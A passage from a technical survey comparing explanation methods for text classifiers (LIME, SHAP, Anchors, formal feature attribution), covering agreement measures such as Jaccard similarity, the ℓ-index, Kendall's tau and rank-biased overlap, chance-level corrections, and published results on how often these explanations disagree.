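A simple calculation shows how an ordinary score combines two questions. Keep or delete every word in a review by tossing a fair coin. Call a word's sufficiency the probability of a positive prediction when the word stays, and its necessity the probability of a negative prediction when the word goes. If every copy has equal weight and there is no penalty, a linear surrogate gives the word a score equal to the difference in average output between copies with the word and copies without it:

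$$\text{score} = \text{sufficiency} - (1 - \text{necessity}) = \text{sufficiency} + \text{necessity} - 1 .$$

| Model and word | Sufficiency | Necessity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, "good" | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Running example, "not" or "bad" | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Model that needs both "great" and "cheap", either word | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model that needs only one of "great" and "cheap", either word | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

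LIME draws its copies differently, so its scores for the running example are slightly lower, at about 0.7 and 0.2 in a long document. The last two rows show why the "and" and "or" models compared earlier could not be distinguished by their equal scores. Each word is necessary but not sufficient in the "and" model, and sufficient but not necessary in the "or" model, so the sum of necessity and sufficiency is the same in both.

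Anchors measures only sufficiency, but it does so for sets of words as well as single words. FRED finds small sets of words whose removal lowers the output as much as possible, which is closer to measuring necessity. Showing the two probabilities separately would let a reader see both what supports a prediction and what it depends on. For single words, this would need only the altered copies of the text that a method like LIME already makes, but pairs such as {not, bad} would still have to be tested together.

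Camburu and colleagues likewise suggest that showing a Shapley explanation and a minimal sufficient subset side by side could help people understand a model. They think users who know how the two differ should choose which explanation to use, and they leave it to future user studies to measure how much each kind, or the combination, helps.

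## How can a ranking of words be compared with a rule?

LIME and SHAP give every word in a review a score, while Anchors returns a few words without scores, so comparing them requires converting one form into the other. The simplest way is to reduce the ranking to a short set of words. Other options are to turn the rules into scores or to test the top-ranked words as if they were a rule. These conversions can lead to quite different conclusions about the same two explanations.

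### Cutting the ranking down to a set

Jaccard similarity compares two sets of words by dividing the number of words they share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two pairs of words that share one word have a similarity of 1/3, because they contain three different words in total. Two one-word sets can only have a similarity of 0 or 1.

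A ranking becomes a set once someone decides how many words to keep. Lopardo and Garreau keep as many words as the anchor contains. Their measure, the ℓ-index, compares each method with the ranking of a logistic model, where the contribution of word $j$ in document $z$ is its coefficient times its TF-IDF entry, $\lambda_j \varphi(z)_j$. For an explainer $E$ and a test corpus $\mathcal{C}$,

$$\ell_E = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|} \sum_{z \in \mathcal{C}} J\big(E_N(z), \Lambda_N(z)\big).$$

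Here $\Lambda_N(z)$ contains the model's $N$ most important words, $E_N(z)$ contains the $N$ most important words according to the explainer, and $N$ is the number of words in the anchor for that document. If the anchor has two words, the index compares them with the model's top two words, and it compares LIME's top two words with the same pair.

Lopardo and Garreau report these averages and standard deviations:

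| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ-index, LIME | 0.96 ± 0.17 | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.94 ± 0.23 |
| ℓ-index, Anchors | 0.67 ± 0.44 | 0.29 ± 0.43 | 0.22 ± 0.35 |
| Seconds per review, LIME | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.45 ± 0.22 | 0.73 ± 0.44 |
| Seconds per review, Anchors | 0.19 ± 0.27 | 3.83 ± 13.95 | 33.87 ± 165.08 |

LIME finds the model's top words almost every time, while Anchors usually misses them on the longer reviews. Anchors is also much slower on those reviews, although the very large standard deviation of its run time on IMDB means that a minority of reviews that take very long to explain raises the average. The two methods take about the same time on the short restaurant reviews.

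The ℓ-index lies between 0 and 1, so if its mean is $\mu$, its standard deviation can't exceed $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, and it reaches that limit only if every value is 0 or 1. On Yelp, the limit is 0.22 for LIME, the same as the reported standard deviation, and 0.45 for Anchors, close to the reported 0.43. Nearly every Yelp review must therefore have been a complete match or a complete miss, which suggests that most of the anchors had only one word. If so, the index mainly tests whether a method finds the model's single most important word, and it reveals little about the rest of LIME's ranking.

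### What the ℓ-index rewards

The index needs a model with a known ranking, so it can't be applied directly to a neural network. The ranking it uses also favours LIME, because LIME ranks the words of a linear model by approximately the same product, $\lambda_j \varphi(z)_j$, as Mardaoui and Garreau proved. Their proof covers the linear total, not the probability that a logistic model computes from it, but an ℓ-index of about 0.95 suggests that this makes little difference to the top words. The index therefore mostly checks whether LIME's estimates match the theory.

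The same thing happens in other benchmarks. *OpenXAI* (2022) scores explanation methods against the coefficients of logistic models, and on its synthetic dataset two gradient-based methods get a perfect 1.000 for agreement with the reference. The gradient of a logistic model is proportional to its coefficients, so a simple gradient method is almost certain to get a perfect score. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) criticise an earlier benchmark for assuming that LIME's explanations are correct. Their own reference, built for images, tables and time series, is the change in the model's output when one component of the input is removed. For the running example ("good", or "not" together with "bad"), that reference would give all three words a score of zero, because deleting any one of them leaves the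 output unchanged.

Anchors is at a disadvantage in two further ways. The first concerns repeated words. The reference counts a word's total contribution over all its occurrences, whereas Anchors favors words with the largest contribution per occurrence. When *A Sea of Words* ranked words by their contribution per occurrence, the average overlap was higher on all three collections of reviews, although the experiments were not otherwise identical. The increase was largest on IMDB (from 0.22 to 0.32), which has the longest reviews and so probably the most repetition.

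A valid anchor can also score badly. In the review "Great food, friendly staff, cheap, but slow and noisy" (contributions 3, 2, 1, −2 and −1), {great, friendly} and {great, cheap} are equally precise anchors. The model's top two words are "great" and "friendly", so the first anchor scores 1 and the second only 1/3. Anchors would pick each half the time, because they are equally precise, and so average 2/3 on this review even though both are valid. Lopardo and Garreau similarly conclude from their results that an anchor is enough for the prediction but need not contain the most important words.

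The index never compares LIME with Anchors directly, but it limits how much they can overlap. One minus the Jaccard similarity behaves like a distance, so if LIME's words are close to the reference and the anchor is far from it, the anchor must also be far from LIME's words. On IMDB, the average distance to the reference is 0.06 for LIME and 0.78 for Anchors. Their average distance from each other must be between 0.72 and 0.84, which puts their overlap between 0.16 and 0.28. The same calculation gives an overlap of 0.24 to 0.34 on Yelp and 0.63 to 0.71 on Restaurants. These bounds are narrow only because LIME is close to the reference. If both methods had scored 0.5, their overlap could have been anything from 0 to 1.

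Letting the anchor determine $N$ causes a different problem, because a short anchor can match LIME perfectly while omitting words that the model uses. In the running example, the anchor {good} sets $N$ to 1, so the overlap is perfect although the anchor omits two such words. With $N = 3$, the Jaccard similarity would fall to 1/3. A comparison could avoid this problem by reporting both the share of the rule's words that are among LIME's top three (1/1) and the share of LIME's top three that are in the rule (1/3). The first share shows whether the rule contains words that LIME ranks low, and the second shows how much of LIME's list the rule leaves out.

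A recent system for detecting attacks on electricity networks has the same weakness. Popoola, Bhattacharya and Govindarasu (2026), in *CyTReX*, compare SHAP scores with rules taken from a simpler model that imitates their classifier. They also set $k$, the number of SHAP features to keep, to the number of different features in the rules. Their consistency score is

$$S = 0.45\,O + 0.10\,D + 0.45\,C,$$

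where $O$ is the overlap between the two sets of features, $D$ is agreement about the direction of their effects, and $C$ is the extent to which the features kept from SHAP include those in the rules. When the two sets have the same size, $O$ and $C$ measure nearly the same thing, so 90% of the score depends on which features the sets share. Direction gets a low weight because, as Popoola and colleagues explain, a SHAP score and a branch of a rule can point in different directions even when both identify the right feature. They describe the weights as design choices that they have yet to test against alternatives.

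### Measures made for two rankings

Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists and used their answers to define six measures of agreement between two lists of scores. Four use only the $k$ features with the largest absolute scores in each list. The other two use any set of features the user chooses.

| Measure | What it counts | Can one side be a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top $k$ that appears in both lists | Yes, if $k$ is the length of the rule |
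| Sign agreement | The same, but the signs must match | No, a rule has no signs |
| Rank agreement | The same, but the positions must match | No, a rule has no positions |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, but both must match | No |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation between the two rankings | Barely, because most words are tied |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of pairs that both lists put in the same order | Only for pairs with one word inside the rule and one outside |

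Suppose one method lists "great" (+), "friendly" (+) and "slow" (−), in that order, and another lists "friendly" (+), "great" (+) and "slow" (+). With $k = 3$, feature agreement is 1, because both lists contain the same words. Sign agreement is 2/3, because "slow" has opposite signs. Rank agreement is 1/3, because only "slow" has the same position in both lists. Signed rank agreement is 0, because no word has both the same position and the same sign. A report that two methods agree or disagree is therefore hard to interpret unless it names the measure.

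Only feature agreement applies to rules without changes, and even it can mislead because it ignores the signs of the scores. In the restaurant review, the three largest scores by absolute value belong to "great", "friendly" and "slow". An anchor for a linear model never includes a word like "slow" that counts against the prediction, so some disagreement with LIME is guaranteed. When comparing a ranking with a rule, it makes more sense to take the top $k$ from the words that support the prediction.

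Giving every word in a rule a plus sign would rescue sign agreement for linear models, but not for rules such as {not, bad}.

A more useful adaptation of pairwise rank agreement measures how often a word inside the rule outranks a word outside it. For the anchor {great, cheap} and a ranking by contribution, five of the six such pairs are in the right order, the exception being that "friendly" outranks "cheap". The score is therefore 0.83, compared with 0.33 for Jaccard similarity with the top two words. This measure uses the whole ranking, does not require choosing $k$ and penalises a near miss only lightly. On the running example, however, the anchor {good} still scores 1, because "good" outranks "not" and "bad".

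Two other measures of agreement between rankings often appear in this literature. Kendall's tau also counts pairs. If $n$ words form $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and close to 0 on average for unrelated ones. Without ties, the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order is $(1+\tau)/2$, so tau is pairwise rank agreement on a different scale. Tau is less useful for comparing a ranking with a rule, because a rule orders few pairs. In a review with 50 distinct words, a two-word rule orders only 96 of the 1,225 pairs and leaves the rest tied.

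Rank-biased overlap gives more weight to the top of the list. It takes the first word of each ranking, then the first two, then the first three and so on, and averages the shared fractions with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step:

$$\mathrm{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} p^{\,i-1}\,\frac{|A_{1:i} \cap B_{1:i}|}{i}.$$

$A_{1:i}$ is the set of the first $i$ words in ranking $A$. Swapping either the first two or the last two words in a ranking of four gives a tau of 0.67, because one pair out of six has changed order. With $p = 0.5$ and the weights rescaled for a list of four, rank-biased overlap is 0.47 after the swap at the top and 0.96 after the swap at the bottom. Most users look only at the first few words, so rank-biased overlap is usually closer to what they would notice.

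*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) argues that the choice of similarity measure is also important when comparing explanations with a known reference. It also warns about references built into synthetic data, because a model trained on the data may not have learned the importance scores that the data's designers intended.

### How much agreement comes from chance

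Two methods that pick words at random will sometimes pick the same ones. If each picks $k$ words from a document with $d$ distinct words, any word picked by the first has a probability of $k/d$ of also being picked by the second. Feature agreement is therefore $k/d$ on average. Jaccard similarity is never higher than feature agreement for sets of equal size, so its chance level is at most $k/d$.

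This matters most when there are few features. In one analysis of tabular data, Krishna and colleagues used the top five of seven features. Random choices would give an average feature agreement of 0.71, and agreement can't fall below 0.6, because two sets of five features from the same seven must share at least three. For news texts they used $k = 11$, a quarter of the average length, which puts the chance level at about 0.25. A feature agreement of 0.6 would therefore be the worst possible result for the tabular data but a fairly good one for the news texts.

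A simple correction puts such results on a common scale:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{\text{observed} - k/d}{1 - k/d}.$$

The chance-corrected score is 0 for agreement at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. An observed agreement of 0.8 becomes 0.30 with five features out of seven, and 0.73 with eleven words out of 44.

The other measures have their own chance levels. By chance, rank agreement averages $1/d$ for any $k$, because each position has a $1/d$ probability of holding the same word in both lists. *OpenXAI* reports that a random explainer scores 0.155 for feature agreement, 0.078 for sign agreement, 0.052 for rank agreement and 0.503 for pairwise rank agreement on the synthetic data. Sign agreement is half of feature agreement because a random sign is right half the time. A pairwise rank agreement of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance, while a feature agreement of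 0.5 would be more than three times the chance level.

The ℓ-index of Anchors on IMDB is low, at 0.22, but well above chance. The reviews average about 230 words, and even if only 100 of them were distinct, a random one-word rule would match the model's top word 1% of the time. For the restaurant reviews, which have about 11 words each, the chance level is roughly 10%. Some of the difference between 0.67 on restaurant reviews and 0.22 on IMDB therefore arises because Anchors has more words to choose from in a long review.

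Random words are a weak baseline because any method that avoided "the" and "of" would beat them. A more demanding baseline would be words chosen at random from those that support the prediction, but neither Lopardo and Garreau nor Krishna and colleagues report one.

### Turning all the rules into scores

Listing every rule that would have worked, and counting how often each word appears, produces a score for each word. Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2023), in *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation*, do this with abductive explanations, the minimal sets of features that guarantee a prediction. If $\mathbb{A}$ is the set of all abductive explanations of a prediction, the formal feature attribution of feature $i$ is

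$$\mathrm{ffa}(i) = \frac{|\{X \in \mathbb{A} : i \in X\}|}{|\mathbb{A}|}.$$

This is the share of explanations that contain the feature. The running example has two abductive explanations, {good} and {not, bad}, so each of the three words appears in half of them and scores 1/2. That seems unfair to "good", which is sufficient alone. A weighted version therefore divides the credit for each explanation among its members:

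$$\mathrm{wffa}(i) = \frac{1}{|\mathbb{A}|} \sum_{X \in \mathbb{A},\; i \in X} \frac{1}{|X|}.$$

"Good" then gets 1/2, while "not" and "bad" get 1/4 each. This is the same order that LIME and Shapley values give.

The table compares both versions with the scores calculated earlier. The LIME values assume a long document and a large bandwidth.

| Model and word | LIME | Shapley | Formal attribution | Weighted version |
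|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, "good" | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Running example, "not" or "bad" | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Needs both "great" and "cheap", either word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Needs only one of "great" and "cheap", either word | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The unweighted version separates the "and" and "or" models, which LIME and Shapley values cannot do under these assumptions. A score of 1 means the word is in every abductive explanation and is therefore necessary, and a score above 0 means it is relevant. Weighting by length corrects the order in the running example but makes those two models indistinguishable again. Yu and colleagues found the two versions almost identical in their experiments, apart from scale. That would happen if each prediction's explanations were all about the same length, which is not true of the running example.

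Biradar, Izza and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations*, independently proposed the same two scores without dividing by the number of explanations. They called these scores the Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices, after measures of voting power. Their third score, the responsibility index, is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. In the running example, it is 1 for "good" and 1/2 for each of the other two words.

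They prove that each index is the only one with a certain set of properties, much as Lundberg and Lee did for SHAP. They also prove that some combinations of properties are impossible. No score based on abductive explanations can always meet these four conditions together: it adds up to 1, treats all features alike, gives zero to irrelevant features, and depends only on the explanations that contain the feature, never falling when there are more of them. The weighted version above fails the last condition. If the running model also accepted "great" alone and the review contained "great", the score of "good" would drop from 1/2 to 1/3, although "good" would be just as sufficient as before. So choosing among these indices still depends on which properties a user wants, as it does with Shapley values.

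Scores built from rules also lack any information the rules leave out. In the restaurant review, formal attribution gives 1 to "great", 1/2 each to "friendly" and "cheap", and 0 to "slow" and "noisy". These scores do not show that "friendly" contributes twice as much as "cheap", or that two words counted against the prediction. *XALIGN* (2026), a visual tool for comparing explanations, makes a similar distinction for rules about a whole model. A high rule count shows how much the model depends on a feature to separate the classes, whereas an attribution score shows how far the feature moves a prediction towards or away from a class.

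Yu and colleagues compared formal attribution with LIME and SHAP on 11 tabular datasets, using boosted decision trees. Averaged over the test cases in each dataset, Kendall's tau ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. Across the 11 datasets, it averages about zero for both methods, so overall the rankings match no better than chance. Rank-biased overlap ranged from 0.39 to 0.68 for LIME and from 0.44 to 0.67 for SHAP, but random rankings of so few features also overlap a good deal. With eight features, their overlap would average 0.56 if every depth counted equally and about 0.25 with $p = 0.5$.

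Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP "fail to get close enough" to formal attribution. Part of the gap arises because they took the absolute values of the LIME and SHAP scores. This ranked features that counted strongly against a prediction near the top, while formal attribution often gives such features zero. In the restaurant review, tau between the signed contributions and formal attribution is 0.8 when ties count as neither agreement nor disagreement. With absolute values it falls to 0.4, because "slow" then outranks "cheap". Keeping the signs would make the comparison more informative.

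Absolute values can't explain every difference. In a small income model from the same paper, the only abductive explanations are {education, hours} and {education, marital status}. Education is in both, so its formal attribution is 1. LIME and SHAP both assign some importance to the "relationship" feature, which is in neither explanation, and they don't rank education first.

Formal attribution takes a lot of computation because it requires a logical description of the classifier and the number of explanations can be very large. If a review had 20 words that contributed equally and any ten of them were enough for the prediction, there would be 184,756 abductive explanations. Yu and colleagues could find every explanation for images of 100 pixels, and after ten seconds their partial lists gave rankings closer to the exact answer than LIME or SHAP did. For images of 784 pixels, they had to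 use their own method's result after two hours as the reference, which favours their method for the same reason that the ℓ-index favours LIME. *Anytime Approximate Formal Feature Attribution* (2023) continues this work with an algorithm that collects explanations for as long as resources allow.

None of these experiments used text. Yu and colleagues calculated exact scores for logistic regression in under a second per case, which sounds promising for linear text classifiers, but their models had only 13 and 16 features. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2026) comes closest to language by applying the same definitions to the characters of a string. A finite automaton reads a string one character at a time and accepts or rejects it. In one of the paper's examples, an automaton accepts "bbbbb". The first two letters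 are enough to explain this, but so is the third letter alone, because the automaton accepts every five-letter string with a "b" in that position. Tracing the automaton's steps would reveal only the first explanation. The method can list all such explanations efficiently, but it needs the complete automaton, and a trained neural text classifier doesn't come with one.

### Testing the top words as a rule

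The reverse conversion requires much less computation. It takes the $k$ words with the highest scores and measures their precision, as Anchors does for its own candidates. This precision can be compared directly with that of an anchor of the same length.

In the running example, LIME's top word, "good", passes this test, but the top two words can fail it for the model that requires either "not" and "bad" or "very" and "good". LIME scores all four words equally, so any two of them could be the top pair. If each word occurs once, the four pairs that mix the two conditions, such as {not, very}, have a precision of only 0.75. A user who read the top two bars of the LIME chart as a sufficient reason would therefore be wrong for four of the six possible pairs, even though every score is correct.

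Checks of this kind on tabular data have had mixed results. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues measured how well explanations predicted a model's output on unseen cases from two datasets. An early version of Anchors was more precise than LIME at every level of coverage, though they acknowledged that the models behaved simply over much of the data, which suits rules. In 2019, Ignatiev and colleagues also read LIME's explanations as rules and searched for counterexamples to them, as they had for the anchors. LIME's explanations failed less often than those of Anchors on four of five datasets, including the income data, where 61.3% of LIME's explanations had a counterexample, against 80.5% for Anchors. The exception was the lending data, where the figures were 24% for LIME and 3% for Anchors. Ignatiev and colleagues saw "no clear winner".

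Rules built from importance scores also depend on the method used to compute the scores. *CFIRE* (2025) combines many local importance scores into a set of rules for a whole model. For the same classifier on tabular data, LIME and a gradient-based method led to rules with different meanings. In one case, the two sets of rules used the feature "recency" for different classes.

Lopardo and colleagues ran a related test on text when they evaluated FRED. They took the top $k$ words from LIME and SHAP, with $k$ set by the length of FRED's own explanation, and compared them with anchors of almost the same average length. For each method, they removed every word outside the explanation at once and measured how much the model's confidence fell, where a smaller fall is better.

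| Model and texts | Anchors | LIME's top words | SHAP's top words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, restaurant reviews | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| RoBERTa, IMDB reviews | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Decision tree, tweets | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Random forest, tweets | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Anchors was designed to find sufficient words, but it does no better here than LIME's top-ranked words, except by a negligible amount on the restaurant reviews. Each figure is an average over about 100 texts with a large spread, so only the differences for RoBERTa on IMDB and the poor results for SHAP on RoBERTa seem worth interpreting. SHAP's results may be partly due to the test replacing words with "UNK", whereas SHAP normally uses the model's own mask symbol.

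For the restaurant reviews, the anchors' average fall in confidence is 0.51, with a standard deviation of 0.49, almost the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. Confidence must therefore have fallen by nearly 1 for about half of the reviews and hardly changed for the rest. The large falls don't contradict the anchors' usual precision of at least 0.95, because Anchors measures precision on copies that keep about half of the other words. RoBERTa's predictions evidently depend heavily on those other words.

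## How much do explanations of trained text classifiers disagree?

Two explanations of the same prediction by a neural text classifier often have little in common. Most of the evidence for this comes from comparing scoring methods with each other, and very few studies test scores and rules together. One that did, *Explainable AI for Text Classification* (Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues, 2024), concluded that score-based explanations have higher fidelity than rule-based ones. Its fidelity figures cover neither LIME nor Anchors, so they don't show which of those two methods has higher fidelity.

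### Scores and rules in one benchmark

Cesarini and colleagues trained three classifiers on IMDB film reviews and explained the most accurate one, a linear support vector classifier with 86% accuracy. They repeated the evaluation with vocabularies of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 words.

Fidelity here is the share of reviews for which a surrogate model predicts the same class as the classifier. This measure only works for a surrogate that imitates the classifier on every review. LIME and Anchors explain one review at a time, so they had to be evaluated with other measures.

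| Explainer | Output | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, whole model | scores | fidelity | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Naive Bayes, whole model | scores | fidelity | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| Decision tree, whole model | rules | fidelity | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| BRCG, whole model | rules | fidelity | 0.55 to 0.63 |
| LIME, one review | scores | correlation between scores and changes in output | 0.91 to 0.94 with 100 or more words |
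| Anchors, one review | rule | share of correct predictions | 0.54 to 0.65 |

The best surrogate's near-perfect fidelity is unsurprising because it is a linear model imitating another linear model. A decision tree might have done better at imitating a random forest. The last two rows can't be compared directly, because one is a correlation and the other a proportion. LIME's correlation fell to −0.02 with a vocabulary of ten words.

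The Anchors figure is more useful as a check on whether anchors hold for other reviews. The original Anchors paper tested whether anchors hold for other examples only on tabular data. With the largest vocabulary, the average anchor had 1.4 words and covered 7% of reviews. The 0.65 is presumably the share of those covered reviews that the rule classified correctly. Random guessing would get about 0.5, and Anchors normally requires 0.95 on altered copies of the original review. The figure comes from only 50 anchors, and the definition doesn't specify whether "correct" means matching the classifier's prediction or the true label. Even so, the result suggests that a short anchor is a poor predictor of the class of other reviews containing the same words.

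### Different scoring methods, same prediction

The other comparisons leave out rules, so they don't directly measure whether scores and rules agree, but their results limit how closely the two can agree. If two lists of top words have a Jaccard similarity of $J$, no rule can have an average similarity above $(1+J)/2$ with the two lists. So when scoring methods disagree strongly, a rule has to disagree with at least one of them.

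*Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) compares LIME, SHAP and each model's built-in importance scores on restaurant reviews, film review sentences, and real and fake hotel reviews. Built-in scores include the coefficients of a support vector machine (SVM) and the attention weights of a neural network, which control how much each word contributes to the network's summary of the text. The paper prints the top ten words for one restaurant review, so readers can count how many words the built-in and LIME lists share.

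| Classifier | Words in both top tens |
|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 9 |
| Linear SVM | 5 |
| LSTM with attention (a neural network that reads words in sequence) | 5 |
| BERT (a pretrained transformer) | 1 |

The review has about 55 distinct words, so two lists of ten picked at random would share about two. The two lists for BERT share only one word, "enough". Their Jaccard similarity is 1/19, so no rule's average Jaccard similarity to the two lists could be more than 0.53.

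A single review is weak evidence, but the averages follow a similar pattern. Different methods generally agreed less on the two neural networks than on the SVM and XGBoost. Agreement was nearly always better than chance, though BERT came close to chance on the hotel reviews. Overlap was not much higher for short lists of words than for long ones, although Lai and colleagues had expected the methods to agree at least on the most important words. Also contrary to their expectations, LIME did not consistently resemble SHAP more than it resembled the built-in scores. Overlap was generally lower for longer texts.

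Krishna and colleagues tested six scoring methods on an LSTM that sorts news sentences into four topics. Four use gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, and the other two are LIME and KernelSHAP. For the top 11 words, two of the gradient methods had a feature agreement of 0.61, or about 0.48 after correction for chance.

Rank agreement, which also compares positions, was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Krishna and colleagues describe this as disagreement on over 90% of the top features. That is misleading, because a word that one method ranks first and another ranks second counts as a disagreement even though both rank it as important.

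Over all words, LIME's scores had a correlation of 0.4 to 0.6 with those of the other methods, and KernelSHAP's had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.4. On images, where the features were large patches instead of single words, LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features and had a rank correlation of 0.90. So the two methods can agree closely, and their disagreement on text must depend partly on the features or the model.

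### How to read a correlation of 0.11

*Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) and its longer version, *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022), report the lowest agreement. Their correlations are the same, so they count as one piece of evidence. Both papers compare LIME with four gradient-based methods on a BiLSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Two of the gradient-based methods are Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. The other two, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP, build on them to approximate Shapley values.

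Kendall's tau between methods averaged 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, excluding comparisons between each SHAP variant and the method it is built on. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows some of the pairs of methods for film reviews (IMDb) and single sentences from film reviews (SST-2).

| Methods compared | BiLSTM, IMDb | BiLSTM, SST-2 | DistilBERT, IMDb | DistilBERT, SST-2 |
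|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and Grad-SHAP | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| LIME and Deep-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.05 |

The two methods in the third row largely agree on the BiLSTM but hardly at all on DistilBERT. This is the most surprising row, because both methods are supposed to approximate Shapley values.

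These numbers still need care, because tau gives the order of unimportant words as much weight as the order of important ones. Suppose two methods rank the top five words of a 100-word review identically and put the other 95 in unrelated orders. On average, tau is then

$$1 - \binom{95}{2}\Big/\binom{100}{2} \approx 0.10 .$$

A user who looked only at the top five would see perfect agreement, even though tau would be about as low as the DistilBERT average. Neely and colleagues show a sentence where nearly all the methods highlight "technically", but the average tau is 0.01.

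The methods could therefore agree well on the top words despite the IMDb results for DistilBERT. That is less likely for SST-2, where sentences average about 20 words. If two methods agreed on the top word but ordered the other words unrelatedly, their average tau would be 0.10. Three of the four pairs in the table are at or below 0.05, so the methods in those pairs probably often disagree even about the most important word.

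### Preferences for certain words and positions

Methods can also differ because each favours certain kinds of words or positions in a text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, looked for such preferences by recording only the highest-scoring token (a word or punctuation mark), which avoids the problem with unimportant words. They compared BERT with ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, and trained each with ten random seeds. Their six scoring methods included LIME and Partition SHAP, a version of SHAP that scores words in groups.

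Kamp and colleagues first tested meaningless sequences of 20 tokens, such as full stops and commas in random order, with random labels. Because there was nothing to learn, no position should have ranked highest more often than another. They measured how far the results departed from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. For BERT, the departure was 0.39 to 0.53 for the plain gradient method, 0.19 to 0.26 for Partition SHAP and 0.15 to 0.24 for LIME. In one comparison on ModernBERT, the plain gradient method was strongly biased towards the start of the sequence, while Integrated Gradients was biased towards full stops over commas.

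ModernBERT's average position preference was no stronger than BERT's on any of the three artificial datasets, and was much weaker on one. But its preference for particular tokens was stronger on all three, so a newer model doesn't necessarily give less biased explanations.

Some of these preferences may come from the models, since a network trained on random labels can still rely on the first token. But the models can't account for the differences between methods, because all six methods explained the same networks.

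In the second, more realistic test, the models had to recognise texts that describe causes and effects, and both did so almost perfectly. Each text had three sentences, and each set of three appeared in every possible order, so position should not have mattered. Most departures were much smaller than in the first test. On causal texts with ModernBERT, the departure was 0.11 for Partition SHAP and 0.01 for LIME.

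In texts without causal language, the methods chose more punctuation and function words such as "the". This fits the earlier finding by Loncour and colleagues that explanations varied more between retrained models when a class had no marker word of its own. Disagreement is probably greatest when the text contains no clear evidence for the predicted class.

### Different models, same prediction

Agreement also depends on the type of model. Thackshanaramana compared models that made the same predictions and found that their SHAP rankings had an average correlation of 0.68 between two tree-based models, but only 0.42 between a tree-based and a linear one. Low agreement was most common on CNAE-9, a text dataset with 856 features, where 61% of pairs had a correlation below 0.5, compared with 12% on a banknote dataset with four features.

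In a follow-up experiment, pairs of neural networks trained on the same data with different seeds had rankings with an average correlation of only 0.55, and 34% of the pairs fell below 0.5. The average between XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.37, so for neural text classifiers, retraining may matter nearly as much as changing the type of model. Pairs of XGBoost models had identical rankings (a correlation of 1), but the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling, so changing the seed probably produced the same model twice. The study did not test transformers.

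The size of the gap between the two kinds of pair depends on the explanation method. With LIME, it shrank from 0.26 to 0.08 on the five datasets tested.

### What broken text does to a neural model

LIME, KernelSHAP and Anchors all delete or mask words, and a neural network may respond to the resulting broken text in ways that have little to do with what it learned.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words, then explains a prediction by replacing the word with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the sentiment training data, so the model's output for it depends largely on the model's earlier training and random starting values. The importance score is the difference between the outputs for the word and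 the symbol, so it also depends on that earlier training and those starting values.

Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to show what the model learned from data, and a score that depends on the random seed doesn't do that. One could still call the score accurate, since the model does give that output, and they accept that there is no doubt about why a particular trained model's output changes when words are removed.

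The methods differ in how many words are missing from the copies of a text they rely on most. If a neural network behaves oddly when words are missing, this will affect some methods' explanations more than others, which is another reason they can disagree. No study described here has measured how much of the disagreement this causes.

Hase and colleagues propose to fix this by also training the classifier on texts with missing tokens. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps between 5% and 50% of its tokens, with the same label. This made the models much more robust to missing words and lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets. But it requires retraining, so it can't help someone who has to explain a model already in use.

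The same paper is one of the few to test LIME and Anchors on the same measures with neural text classifiers. It measured how much of the model's confidence remained when only the selected words were kept, and how much confidence fell when they were removed. Given the same amount of computation, neither method consistently beat a random search, which tries random sets of words and keeps the best. Only the paper's new search method did. The comparison favours search methods because they optimise the measures directly, but it still shows that neither LIME nor Anchors reliably finds the best words by these measures.

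### Replacing words instead of deleting them

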